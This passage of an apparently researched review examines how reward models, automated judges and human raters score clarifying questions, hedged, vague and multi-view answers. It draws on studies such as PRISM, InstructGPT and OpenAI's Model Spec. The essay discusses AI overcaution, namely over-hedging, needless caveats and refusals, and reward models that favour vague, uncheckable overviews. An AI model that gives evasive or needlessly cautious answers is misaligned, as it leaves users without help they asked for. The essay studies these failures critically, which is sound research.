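Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an automated judge prefers some ways of handling underspecified requests over others. They took such requests from CocoNot, a set of prompts that models shouldn't simply comply with, and collected responses from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They kept only the responses that CocoNot's evaluation had accepted. GPT-4o then sorted these into multi-view answers and clarifying questions, and the judge scored each response separately.

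Multi-view answers averaged 8.48 out of 10 and clarifying questions 6.94. Both kinds of response admit that the request has more than one reading, so that admission alone can't explain the gap. The lower scores went to responses that left the user without an answer for the moment. The test included no direct answers, so it can't show whether a clarifying question would have scored below a confident guess.

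The 1.5-point gap may have other causes. The researchers compared average scores for different sets of responses. They didn't pair a clarifying question with a multi-view answer to the same request, or control for length. Their sorting prompt also put clarifying questions in a class called "refusal", for responses that couldn't fully meet the request and asked for more detail. Some responses in that class may have read more like apologies than questions. In a separate comparison of refusals, flat statements of inability lost 71% of the judge's comparisons and won 22%.

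In the small test from the previous section, people more often preferred a clarifying question to a full list of answers, but unlike the judge, they saw what happened after the question.

There is much less evidence that judges in actual benchmarks rate clarifying questions below other responses. Zhang and colleagues used one of their new reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, an automated benchmark built from real user requests. Eight were underspecified, and in six of those at least one model had asked for clarification. The response asking for clarification lost in five of the six.

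Six cases are far too few to estimate a rate. If each result were a coin toss, five or more losses would happen about 11% of the time. The prompts were also chosen for being divisive, and the responses differed in other ways.

In one published example, a user wanted three Spanish translations of an obscure English phrase. Gemini 1.5 warned that the phrase was suggestive and asked what it meant. GPT-4 Turbo noted that the phrase was ambiguous and offered three translations for different contexts. Gemini's response scored 2 and GPT-4 Turbo's scored 8. This fits the CocoNot result, because GPT-4 Turbo's response also acknowledged the ambiguity. The warning may also have lowered Gemini's score.

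These judges and responses are from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now well behind the best models. A newer judge, GPT-5, was more favourable to asking when Yang and colleagues had it compare the output of their clarification system with that of other models on 100 requests. Their system won more often than it lost against most rivals, and expert and general users gave broadly similar verdicts. Ties were more common against stronger models, which often asked a reasonable question themselves.

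GPT-5 therefore doesn't seem to reject responses just for asking questions. But this test compared whole systems and didn't directly compare clarifying questions with multi-view answers. Nobody has shown whether a current judge would reproduce the gap between 8.48 and 6.94.

### What a judge needs in order to score a question

Part of the gap could be a fair judgment of the first turn. A multi-view answer gives the user something to read immediately, and the judge can check whether each part is accurate. The value of a question depends on the user's reply, which a single-turn judge never sees. Still, the judge can work out from the request which readings are plausible, whether they lead to different answers and whether the user is likely to know the answer to the model's question. That may be enough to separate a useful question from a needless one, though not to predict how well the model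 would use the reply.

Extra information can make single-turn judgments more reliable. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) adds invented follow-up questions and answers to an underspecified request before anyone judges the responses. For the care-home request, an answer might state that the father's doctor considers him able to decide for himself. The added context raised agreement between evaluators by 3 to 10 percentage points and made them rely less on surface features such as style. It sometimes changed which of two models ranked higher.

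This works well for comparing answers, but it could mislead a judge that is evaluating clarifying questions. A response that asks for the doctor's opinion may look redundant to a judge that already has it, even though the model that wrote the response didn't have it.

*When and What to Ask* (2026) avoids this by giving the judge a list of what the request leaves out. At each turn before the last, a question scores 1.0 if it covers everything on the list, 0.8 if it covers only some items, and −0.8 if it covers none. Answering too early scores −2.0. The list lets the judge reward a good question before the user replies.

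The method assumes that the missing information is worth asking about. The researchers deliberately removed this information from the requests, and the penalty for answering early would be unfair if the user's meaning were obvious without it.

An automated judge's score for a clarifying question can also reflect the judge's instructions as much as any bias of its own. *TIPS* (2026) instructs its judge to accept a response that declines or asks for clarification when a request is underspecified, and to mark a direct answer unacceptable. If the user writes "What's the capital" and the model says Paris, the model fails. It is unclear how these instructions apply to a multi-view answer, the kind that did best in Zhang and colleagues' test.

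For the care-home request, a list of missing items could include the father's medical condition, his ability to make decisions and the help available at home, but not the correct balance between his safety and his freedom, because the user doesn't have that information. A multi-view answer can describe that conflict in the first turn, and the judge can check whether it presents each position fairly. Seeing only one turn therefore limits the judge less when the uncertainty is about values than when it is about facts the user could supply.

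## When vague or cautious answers score higher

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that four public reward models scored a vague answer higher than a specific one about 61% of the time. Reward models also tend to score "I'm not sure, but I think..." below the same answer without the hedge, but this does not mean that they favor specific answers.

### Rewriting an answer to make it vaguer

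The responses in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena differ in many ways at once. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead tried to change one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. By vagueness they mean making many broad claims rather than a few specific ones.

The researchers tested vagueness on 100 questions about research in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an answer, then rewrote it as an overview that sounded comprehensive but explained little. It then rewrote the overview as a precise answer of roughly the same length. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because rewriting can itself change a response's score.

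On a question about how NLP researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions, people preferred a specific answer, but the reward models scored a vague one higher. The specific answer discusses newer language models, "notably BERT and GPT variants", and how developers can train them on ambiguous dialogues. The vague answer calls the subject a "multifaceted research area" and, on evaluation, offers only the phrase "automated and human-centric metrics".

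Three people judged each pair of answers. In the vagueness comparisons, the reward models disagreed with the majority more than half of the time. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as automated judges, also chose vague answers more often than people did.

The researchers were the judges in this test because the questions required expertise. They weren't neutral, since they had chosen scientific questions on the view that a preference for vague answers there would be a clear flaw. They report 85.7% agreement, but their measure counts a two-to-one split as 67%, so all three agreed on only about 57% of the pairs.

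Formatting may also have influenced the scores. In the published example, the vague answer has eight labelled headings, while the specific one is ordinary prose. In the separate test of formatting, the reward models scored the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time. If many of the vague rewrites had headings, some of the apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for structure.

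### How vagueness differs from hedging

A hedge tells the user how sure the model is. Vagueness concerns how much the response says. A response to the care-home request can have either feature without the other:

| | No hedge | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "Start arranging the move now, before he has a worse fall." | "I'm not sure, but I think a move is probably right." |
| Vague | "Decisions about care involve safety, independence, family and finances." | "It's hard to say, as many things could matter here." |

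Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may escape penalties in training data because raters struggle to find errors in them. "Decisions about care involve safety, independence, family and finances" is one such statement. A hedged answer can still make a claim that a rater can check. For example, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville" names the wrong city.

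Reward models could therefore penalise hedges and still favour vague answers. The instruction for the vague rewrites was to be broad, with no mention of expressing doubt. An unhedged vague response contains little that a judge could mark as wrong and doesn't sound unsure. If training rewards this combination, a model that lacks the answer might learn to make broad, safe statements in a confident tone. That would be worse for the user than a hedge, because nothing in the response would warn them that the model lacks the answer. This is a conjecture, since no study described so far has scored all four kinds of response to the same requests.

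Unlike a vague overview, a multi-view answer gives the user definite positions to choose from, such as "Some families put safety first. Others hold that a man may take risks in his own home." But both kinds of answer cover several considerations, so a judge that favors breadth might reward both. This could partly explain why an automated judge in *Diverging Preferences* scored multi-view answers above clarifying questions.

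### Whether the training data explains the preference

All four reward models were trained on the same set of about 80,000 comparisons, assembled by the Skywork project. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these comparisons. When only one of the two responses had list formatting, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. Training on these comparisons could have led a reward model to give higher scores to responses with either feature.

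There is weaker evidence that the reward models learned to prefer vagueness from their training data. The researchers report that vagueness had about the same correlation with the preferred response in the training data as with people's choices between the rewrites. Those people leaned towards the specific versions, so the training data probably didn't contain a strong preference for vague ones. The reward models may have picked up something that accompanies vagueness, such as breadth or headings. Across all five features, the average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

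Wang and colleagues point out that the Skywork collection combines datasets labelled by people with others labelled by language models. Some of its biases may have come from the models.

The researchers also tried to remove the preference by adding training examples. They took records in which neither response was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected response vague, and trained the reward models to prefer the unchanged response. After training on 1,000 of these examples, the reward models chose the vague version in roughly 31% of pairs, a drop of about 30 percentage points. Their disagreement with people fell by about 23 points, and their scores on the general benchmark RewardBench barely changed.

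GPT-4o wrote the vague responses for both training and testing under the same instruction, so the reward models may partly have learned to recognise its style of overview. The instruction included touching briefly on a wide range of considerations. A reward model that learns to score such text lower might also mark down a good answer that presents several views, but the researchers didn't test this.

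### InstructGPT and the pumpkin

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described excessive caution in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that they trained on raters' rankings. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result. It listed factors such as the cannonball's size and density, then several outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. The researchers thought the pumpkin would very likely explode.

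They called this over-hedging, but the reply isn't a hedged answer in the narrower sense, such as "I'm not sure, but I think it would explode". It states that no one can know the answer, then lists possible outcomes. The most likely outcome is on the list, but the user can't tell which one it is.

Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT over-hedged partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", or admitting the limits of one's knowledge. Raters may therefore have favoured hedged responses, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. The researchers didn't test this explanation or count how often InstructGPT over-hedged.

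The paper's published instructions don't settle the matter. They are an excerpt from the instructions for the final evaluations, which told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. When raters produced the training data, helpfulness came first. The excerpt doesn't mention rewarding humility, and one of its examples discourages a needless hedge. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should reject the premise, not reply "It's not totally clear".

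The excerpt is more favourable to clarifying questions when requests are confusing. It lists asking for clarification and explaining what is confusing as helpful "if an instruction is too confusing". Under another rule, models should answer the question users meant to ask, even if it was badly worded. A rater following both rules would accept a clarifying question about an unintelligible request, but might prefer a sensible guess when the meaning was only slightly unclear.

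These rules would have applied to few of the training prompts. Raters labelled 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous and 1.1% as requests for a moral judgment. Raters could also mark a response as expressing a moral judgment, but Ouyang and colleagues don't report how these marks related to the rankings.

Another possible explanation for InstructGPT's hedging is that raters often had to choose between a hedge and a clearly wrong answer. Before this training, GPT-3 answered the same question by saying that a pumpkin is "a strong magnet". Raters would have been right to prefer a hedge to an answer that bad, whatever their instructions. The reward model could then have learned to score hedges higher, even on questions with obvious answers.

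Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the same pairs to two groups of raters and telling only one group to reward humility. Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how different instructions affect the data.

### What newer guidelines tell raters

Wang and colleagues published much fuller guidelines with HelpSteer3-Preference, their dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Under these guidelines, if a question is ambiguous, rests on a false premise or has no definite answer, raters should generally prefer the response that addresses the problem. But they shouldn't fault a response for ignoring an ambiguity if it makes sense and follows a natural reading of the request. For example, "capital" in "What's the capital of France?" could in theory mean financial capital, but raters shouldn't penalize a model for answering "Paris".

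These rules allow useful questions and discourage needless ones, but raters could still apply them differently. Raters must rank responses by overall helpfulness first, and the guidelines describe a perfectly helpful response as one that acts on the user's request accurately and to the point, which a clarifying question doesn't yet do. The preference for addressing ambiguity comes under correctness, which ranks second. One rater might therefore give a good question a low helpfulness score, while another might follow the separate reminder that a question is sometimes the best response.

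If two responses seem tied, raters should slightly prefer the shorter one. This would often favour a clarifying question, whereas the double-turn method of Zhang, Knox and Choi favours the direct answer in a tie.

The guidelines also tell raters to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. The care-home request raises medical and legal issues, so a careful rater might well skip it. A reward model trained on this dataset would then have to generalise from less serious requests, where a wrong guess does little harm.

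Published guidelines don't show how raters applied them. Wang and colleagues looked for common words in raters' written reasons and found that 49.5% of the reasons contained words about clarity and coherence. The search list included "direct" and "directly" as positive and "vague" and "unclear" as negative. This suggests that raters often had directness in mind, but the analysis has no category for clarifying questions or admissions of uncertainty. A rater might also call an answer vague because it hedges, or praise it as direct despite the hedging.

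The company that manages raters may also affect how strongly they favour a response. Raters managed by Scale AI usually said that one response was clearly better, while those managed by Translated, who worked on prompts in other languages, more often recorded a slight preference or a near tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, or that Translated's prompts were easier. The written guidelines were broadly the same, so they can't fully explain the difference.

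### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. When it released the first draft, *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI planned for researchers and raters to use it as guidelines for creating training data. OpenAI now says the spec is mainly for people who want to understand or debate the intended behaviour, though it also trains and tests models against it.

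One example in OpenAI's October 2025 version compares an acceptable and an unacceptable response to a user who asks, "should I buy Acme stock?" The acceptable response declines to give direct advice but says that most people do better with broad index funds, offers to set out the case for and against Acme, and asks how the user would like to proceed. The unacceptable response also declines, but it is vague, adding only that the decision "involves considering your financial goals, timeline, and risk tolerance".

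Overconfident answers are also unacceptable, as in a medical example where a user gets dizzy on standing up and the response is a flat diagnosis, "You have orthostatic hypotension." The acceptable response is cautious but still specific. It names the same condition as the typical explanation, mentions several causes and explains when to see a doctor.

The care-home request most resembles an example in which a user asks whether to break up with a partner. The acceptable reply begins, "Only you can decide what's right for you". OpenAI's general rule here is that the model should help people find their own way, not decide for them. That rule concerns users' decisions about their own lives, whereas this decision is about the user's father. "Yes. Start arranging the move now" would seem to break the rule, but "Only you can decide" would give the user an authority that the father might dispute.

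The Spec protects clarifying questions and hedges less strongly than it protects objectivity. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists asking clarifying questions and expressing uncertainty as "guideline" rules, and keeping an objective point of view as a "user" rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that context can implicitly override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level rule. A model might therefore skip a clarifying question because the user seems to be in a hurry, but that wouldn't be a reason to take sides.

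According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models, which it rewrote in January 2026. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the constitution directly in training, including to rank responses, and that the document relies more on general principles than on fixed rules. Its wording can therefore affect rewards without a human rater applying it. How a clarifying question ranks would depend on how the ranking model applies those principles.

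### How models and graders apply these policies

OpenAI says its Model Spec is a target and that training can accidentally teach models to behave differently. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 short conversations to measure how closely OpenAI's models follow the Spec. An automated judge, GPT-5 Thinking, scored each response five times from 1 to 7, based on the Spec, the conversation and a short note on what the model should do in that case. A response passed if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

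These totals cover everything from following instructions to writing style. Guo and Wolfe also compare models by broad section of the Spec, but they don't give separate results for clarifying questions or hedges. A higher total therefore doesn't show that a model asks better questions.

Their method shows that a written policy is hard to apply on its own. In theory, the judge should need only the Spec, but Guo and Wolfe found it was more accurate with the added notes. They checked the notes against people's labels for sample responses. For the care-home request, someone would have to decide whether a firm recommendation passes and write that in a note, and the judge would then largely enforce that person's opinion.

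User feedback also affects how cautious a model is. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said the update reflected user feedback. Users may have objected to both needless caution and excessive certainty in the same model. OpenAI gives no figures for either complaint, or for how often the removed caveats had been useful.

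### Which findings conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once the kinds of response and the judges are separated.

| Findings | What differs | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models penalise hedged facts but favour vague overviews | The kind of response | No |
| Chatbot Arena visitors penalise noncommittal framing, but reward models favour vague overviews | Mainly who judges | No, but reward models may depart from people's preferences |
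| HH-RLHF raters penalise uncertainty and deflection, but OpenAI's raters may have rewarded hedges | The instructions and the responses compared | Unclear, because OpenAI's researchers only suspected this |
| InstructGPT over-hedged, but Zhou and colleagues found more confident wording after reward training | The questions and the evidence | Yes, at least in part |

The last pair of findings conflicts most directly, because both concern how reward training changed models in the GPT-3 family. Zhou and colleagues counted phrases in answers to multiple-choice questions, while Ouyang and colleagues chose a few examples from open questions. The counts are better evidence of how often models hedged, but they may not apply to an open question like the one about the pumpkin. Training could have made models more confident on multiple-choice questions and more evasive on open ones.

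If so, this would affect the care-home request, which is also an open question. A model trained to avoid both hedges and checkable claims might tell the family that care decisions involve many factors, rather than tell them what to do. That would leave the decision with them without helping them make it.

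## Raters' choices on abortion, religion and other contested topics

Much of the preference data described so far comes from everyday requests, where the user often needs a direct answer. Two public datasets are closer to the care-home request because their developers invited raters to talk about their values. Raters in one of them, PRISM, again disliked responses that expressed uncertainty instead of answering. But they also disliked firm opinions, so the preference for direct answers doesn't simply carry over to contested topics. There is much less evidence about clarifying questions.

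### Who rated the responses, and where the responses came from

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, including samples matched to the US and British censuses. In late 2023, they asked each participant to hold six conversations with language models. In two "unguided" conversations, participants could discuss anything. In two "values guided" ones, they chose something important to them, such as religion, family or politics, and in two "controversy guided" ones, they chose something on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree.

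Participants wrote the opening prompts themselves, and up to four of 21 models replied to each. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what makes a good response. They told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, partly to keep length from influencing the ratings.

Community Alignment, a larger dataset from Meta, contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Raters chose the best of four responses to either a set prompt or one they wrote themselves. On the first turn, one model wrote three of the responses together and was instructed to make them represent diverse values. The fourth was an ordinary response from Meta's Llama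 model.

According to Movva and colleagues, Community Alignment's raters received the same "values-guided" instruction as PRISM's. But Community Alignment's published examples include requests about booking flights, dressing for a formal event and building a website, so many of its prompts may be much less contested than that instruction suggests.

### Neutral in tone, but with something to say

Movva and colleagues applied their autoencoder method to both datasets. For PRISM, they compared the highest- and lowest-rated responses in each turn. The table gives the results most relevant to contested topics, with descriptions slightly reworded.

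| What the response does (PRISM) | Win-rate change (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an informative answer of several sentences, not a refusal or brief acknowledgment | +44 | 23% |
| Addresses an abortion prompt directly, with substantive information | +11 | 4% |
| Uses a neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 | 10% |
| Discusses religion neutrally and on topic | +9 | 6% |
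| Avoids moral or political judgments and controversial topics | +8 | 12% |
| Uses the first person and shares personal experiences or opinions | +2 | 11% |
| Doesn't present both sides' arguments | 0 | 12% |
| Asks a follow-up question to clarify or elaborate | −5 | 27% |
| Asserts definitive opinions rather than uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |
| Avoids personal opinions and uses a neutral, informational tone | −8 | 24% |
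| Says it is unsure and doesn't answer | −10 | 12% |
| Declines to give a view of its own on a controversial subject | −14 | 20% |

Raters chose responses that asserted definitive opinions about 46% of the time, responses in a neutral, non-partisan tone about 54.5% of the time, and responses in which the model wouldn't express a view 43% of the time. Movva and colleagues conclude that these raters wanted the model to respond "with the right amount of balance".

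Replies tended to lose both when they stated definitive opinions and when they withheld personal ones, which seems contradictory. Raters may have rejected the replies that withheld opinions because they were empty. "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions on abortion" contains almost no information, and the largest effect in the table was a preference for informative answers over refusals and brief acknowledgments, by 72 to 28. Sharing personal opinions gained only 2 points, so there is little sign that raters wanted to hear the model's opinions.

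The same explanation could account for the opposite results on neutral tone. A neutral tone without partisan language gained 9 points, while a neutral, informational tone without personal opinions lost 8. Raters could have liked neutrality and still rejected the second kind of response if it more often avoided the subject. But this is a guess, because the descriptions are approximate.

Movva and colleagues also say that PRISM's raters prefer responses that present several viewpoints. They base this on the gains for neutral tone and for neutral discussion of religion, but a response can sound neutral while giving only one position. Their appendix includes a more direct measure, the feature for not presenting both sides' arguments, and its effect is zero. These results are therefore much stronger evidence that raters prefer a neutral tone than that they prefer answers with several viewpoints.

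The averages also mix different kinds of conversation. Participants chose a values or controversy topic in about 61% of PRISM conversations, and the rest were unguided. The features for abortion and religion concern contested topics, but raters' dislike of uncertainty could come partly from conversations in which they asked for recipes or travel advice.

### Phrases that signal caution or several viewpoints

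*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a later analysis of PRISM, does separate the three kinds of conversation. It studies 29,347 first-turn responses and compares each one only with others to the same prompt. It measures twelve text features, including how many phrases from three lists each response contains. The viewpoint list includes "some people argue", "both sides" and "depends on". The caution list includes "seek professional help", "risk" and "it is important to note". The refusal list includes "as an AI", "I cannot provide" and "I do not have personal opinions".

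Their regression controlled for the other features, the model that wrote the response and the response's position on the screen. An increase of one standard deviation in viewpoint phrases was associated with a rating 0.65 points higher out of 100. The figure was 0.05 for caution phrases, −2.14 for refusal phrases and 5.56 for length, which had the strongest association. The viewpoint figure is tiny compared with the typical 52-point gap between a participant's highest and lowest ratings for the same prompt. It also fell to 0.01 in later turns, where participants compared two replies from the same model. Like the zero for presenting both sides, this suggests that raters gave little credit for mentioning other views.

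The caution result provides almost no evidence about hedged answers, because the list covers warnings about safety and advice to consult a professional, but not "I'm not sure" or "probably". A response can contain many such warnings and still give a firm moral verdict. None of the twelve features records whether a response asks a question.

The penalty for refusal phrases was 1.18 points smaller in controversy conversations than in unguided ones. If each kind of conversation is weighted by how many there were, the penalty was roughly 2.7 points in unguided conversations and 1.5 in controversy ones. Raters still marked disclaimers down on divisive topics, but they seem somewhat more tolerant of them there, which fits the idea that they see a reason for restraint.

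Counting phrases may also miss what raters value. Before the conversations began, participants rated the importance of a model that "summarises multiple viewpoints or different worldviews" at 76 out of 100 on average. Those who valued this above other qualities didn't give noticeably more weight to phrases such as "some people argue", but they did give higher ratings to models that other participants had credited with covering several viewpoints. Some raters probably do want multi-view answers, and the phrase list is a poor way to detect such answers.

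### Follow-up questions in PRISM

The follow-up question feature was active in 27% of PRISM's pairs, more than any other feature. Raters chose the response with more of it about 47.5% of the time and the other response about 52.5% of the time, a gap of 5 points. Movva and colleagues count 13 of PRISM's 23 features as statistically significant. Thirteen features have effects larger than 6 points, so this one may not be significant, although small effects are easier to detect in common features.

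If a reward model learned this margin exactly, then by the calculation in the first section, training with β = 0.1 would cut clarifying questions from 20% of replies to about 8%.

Kirk and colleagues found the reverse in the same dataset. In a regression on all the responses, those that ended in a question mark received higher ratings. Their example is "Would you like to know more?", an offer that usually follows an answer. Movva and colleagues' feature also covers clarifying questions, some of which probably replaced the answer. Under a 50-word limit, even a question added to an answer leaves less room for information.

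The studies also differ in method. Kirk and colleagues controlled for features such as refusals and numbered lists, whereas Movva and colleagues controlled only for length and left out the middle-rated responses. Kirk and colleagues warn that their features explain only 6% of the variation in ratings, and that they didn't fully separate the effects of style from those of content or of which model wrote the response.

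At least one participant wanted to be asked more questions, writing in feedback on a conversation that "it was missing asking me questions, a conversation is a back and forth".

Neither analysis reports the effect of questions separately for contested topics, so nobody has shown whether PRISM's raters penalised a clarifying question about abortion more or less than one about a recipe. The public data would allow a better test because it records which of three kinds each conversation was. Researchers could separate questions that replace an answer from questions that follow one, then compare their ratings across the three kinds of conversation.

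Even that test would miss much of what matters in the care-home case. PRISM's participants were paid to start a discussion, and most had no decision that depended on the reply. A daughter who has to decide about her father this week might welcome a clarifying question more than someone who types "Does God exist?" to see what a model will write would.

### What Community Alignment could not measure

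In Community Alignment, responses gained 1 point when they made the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances instead of giving a definitive recommendation. This effect was not statistically significant, although the effects of 29 of the dataset's 31 features were. Raters apparently had no general preference for or against such conditional answers.

This is weak evidence about moral questions, because many conditional answers are about facts rather than values. In one example, the response says that intermediate language skills are enough for most jobs but senior posts may require more. The rater liked this and called another response "too strict".

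None of the 31 features concerns clarifying questions. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences raters express from those a dataset can measure, which depend on how its responses differ. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, which differed in tone and in whether they engaged at all. Community Alignment's responses came mainly from one model and were meant to represent different values, so they differed mostly in content.

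For the care-home request, a model with that instruction might write one response about the duty to protect a parent, one about the father's independence and one about the cost to the whole family. If all three were direct answers, a rater who would rather have seen "What has your father said he wants?" could only pick the least bad. Zhang, Milli and colleagues compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. The absence of a feature for questions doesn't prove that no response asked one, since the autoencoder captures only the most prominent differences. But the dataset was not designed to test a preference for questions.

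Zhang, Milli and colleagues tried to teach Llama models to favour particular values, such as traditional over secular ones, using PRISM's prompts and a GPT-4o judge told to pick the response closer to the chosen value. When the candidate responses were sampled independently, even from 21 models, the trained models beat the originals only slightly more often than chance. The researchers attribute this to the candidates differing too little in the values they reflected. When a single model instead wrote candidates to represent diverse values, most trained models won about 70–90% of comparisons. The judge made mistakes, matching hand labels in 86% of test comparisons for one pair of values and 78% for the other, but the researchers used the same judge throughout.

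A developer could apply the same technique to questions by having a model write a direct answer, a clarifying question, a hedged answer, a multi-view answer and a refusal for each prompt, then asking raters to choose among them. No public dataset seems to contain such comparisons for value-laden prompts.

Community Alignment could teach a reward model to avoid ethical reflection even when a user needs it. Its raters strongly preferred practical suggestions that didn't recast the request as an ethical, philosophical or systemic issue, a gain of 36 points. Movva and colleagues' estimates of how much this preference varies between raters imply that only about 4% lean the other way. The preference makes sense when someone wants help with an outfit, but the user making the care-home request also needs to think about the ethical issue. A reward model that had learned this preference might favour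 a checklist for arranging the move.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, and this one offered a balanced option. For each prompt, participants chose among a balanced response, two responses from opposite ends of a value dimension, and a default Llama response. The researchers scored one end as 1, the balanced response as 0.5 and the other end as 0, then averaged each person's scores. The averages clustered around 0.5.

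The survey shows that people differ widely in the values they want responses to reflect. An average of 0.5 doesn't show that people preferred balance or how often they chose the balanced response, because someone who alternated between the two ends would also average 0.5. The prompts were also everyday requests rather than moral dilemmas.

### Approval of balanced political answers

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) tested balance more directly, in a large study of AI responses on contentious political issues. People's approval was less than 10% lower for balanced responses than for responses written for their own side, which is good evidence that people with strong political views can accept a balanced answer. However, average approval on either side rarely exceeded 0.70, and models did worse when the user's prompt was politically charged.

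Raters can approve of one response but choose another, however, and reward models usually learn from choices. Suppose 55 of 100 raters are liberal and 45 are conservative. Each liberal slightly prefers a liberal response to a balanced one, and each conservative strongly prefers the balanced one. The liberal response wins by 55 to 45, even though the balanced one has higher average approval. Training could enlarge that lead, as in the first section's example. A developer who wanted balanced answers would do better to reward approval from both sides than to count votes.

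The study compared only balanced and one-sided responses, so it does not estimate how people would rate a clarifying question or a response that said who should make the decision.

### Reward scores on political questions

Few studies test reward models on value-laden prompts, and most of those measure political lean. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) built reward models from written rubrics and tested them on 2,000 questions spanning 25 political topics. The paper scores each response from −3, if liberal Americans would receive it more favourably, to +3, if conservatives would, with zero meaning neither side would. The scale can't distinguish a firm verdict that both sides liked from a multi-view answer or a clarifying question, because all three could score zero.

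*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores how far a response commits itself and favours commitment. Its helpfulness rubric penalises "verdict avoidance", meaning long responses that list facts about both sides but deliberately avoid any evaluation. Under the rubric, a truly balanced response should bring the perspectives together into "a meaningful assessment".

This is a reasonable way to discourage empty answers. A response that ends by calling abortion "a significant debate" tells the user nothing new. But the rubric could also penalise an answer to the care-home request that sets out the cases for safety and independence, then stops because the choice belongs to the family. In that case, the preference for a verdict would come from the researchers' instructions, regardless of what raters thought.

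Fein and colleagues ran tests on factual answers, but there seems to be no equivalent for moral questions. Nobody appears to have published a standard reward model's scores for a direct answer, a hedged answer, a multi-view answer and a clarifying question on the same moral request. Researchers have studied automated judges slightly more, as in Radharapu and colleagues' work on opposing arguments, but that study didn't include clarifying questions.

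### How people rate moral advisers

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before answering, some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

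| Measure | ChatGPT-5.5 | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested an amount | 64% | 33% |
| Affirmed what the participant planned to do | 87% | 47% |
| Words per conversation | 525 | 65 |
| Average final donation | £25.80 | £28.30 |

Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 to 1 standard deviation. ChatGPT also stated a preference and gave reasons more often, so participants may have liked it for committing to an answer. But it also wrote eight times as much and was far more likely to agree with them, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Donations didn't differ significantly between advisers, and participants without an adviser gave a similar amount, £30.40.

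When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversation, it suggested an average of about £37, almost the same as the human advisers. The researchers think it accommodated the user's perspective. A model that commits to an answer on a moral question may therefore leave the user's view unchanged while making it look like independent advice.

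*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that moral advice from ChatGPT does change people's judgments, whether or not ChatGPT gives reasons for it. The paper's explanation is that a moral dilemma is a burden, and people will accept almost any advice that relieves them of it.

If that is right, people who face a real dilemma might rate a firm verdict highly because it brings relief, while a clarifying question prolongs the discomfort. PRISM's participants mostly weren't facing such a dilemma, which could be one reason they disliked definitive opinions. The raters who produce preference data usually aren't facing one either, so they may value verdicts less than the people who have to decide. Even if those people prefer a verdict, it may not leave them better off.

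*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how people choose among AI advisers whose recommendations and value-based reasons match their own to different degrees. It cites earlier evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. The advisers all take a position, but they differ in what they recommend and why.

None of these experiments compared how people respond to the same moral advice when it is stated firmly, hedged, or preceded by a clarifying question, so there is no direct evidence that people trust a moral adviser less for asking.

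### Respect for open questions, or a taste for balance

The PRISM results could mean that raters recognise abortion and religion as open questions and want the model to leave them open. They could also mean that raters like responses that sound informed and even-handed, and don't care whether the decision is left to the people it concerns.

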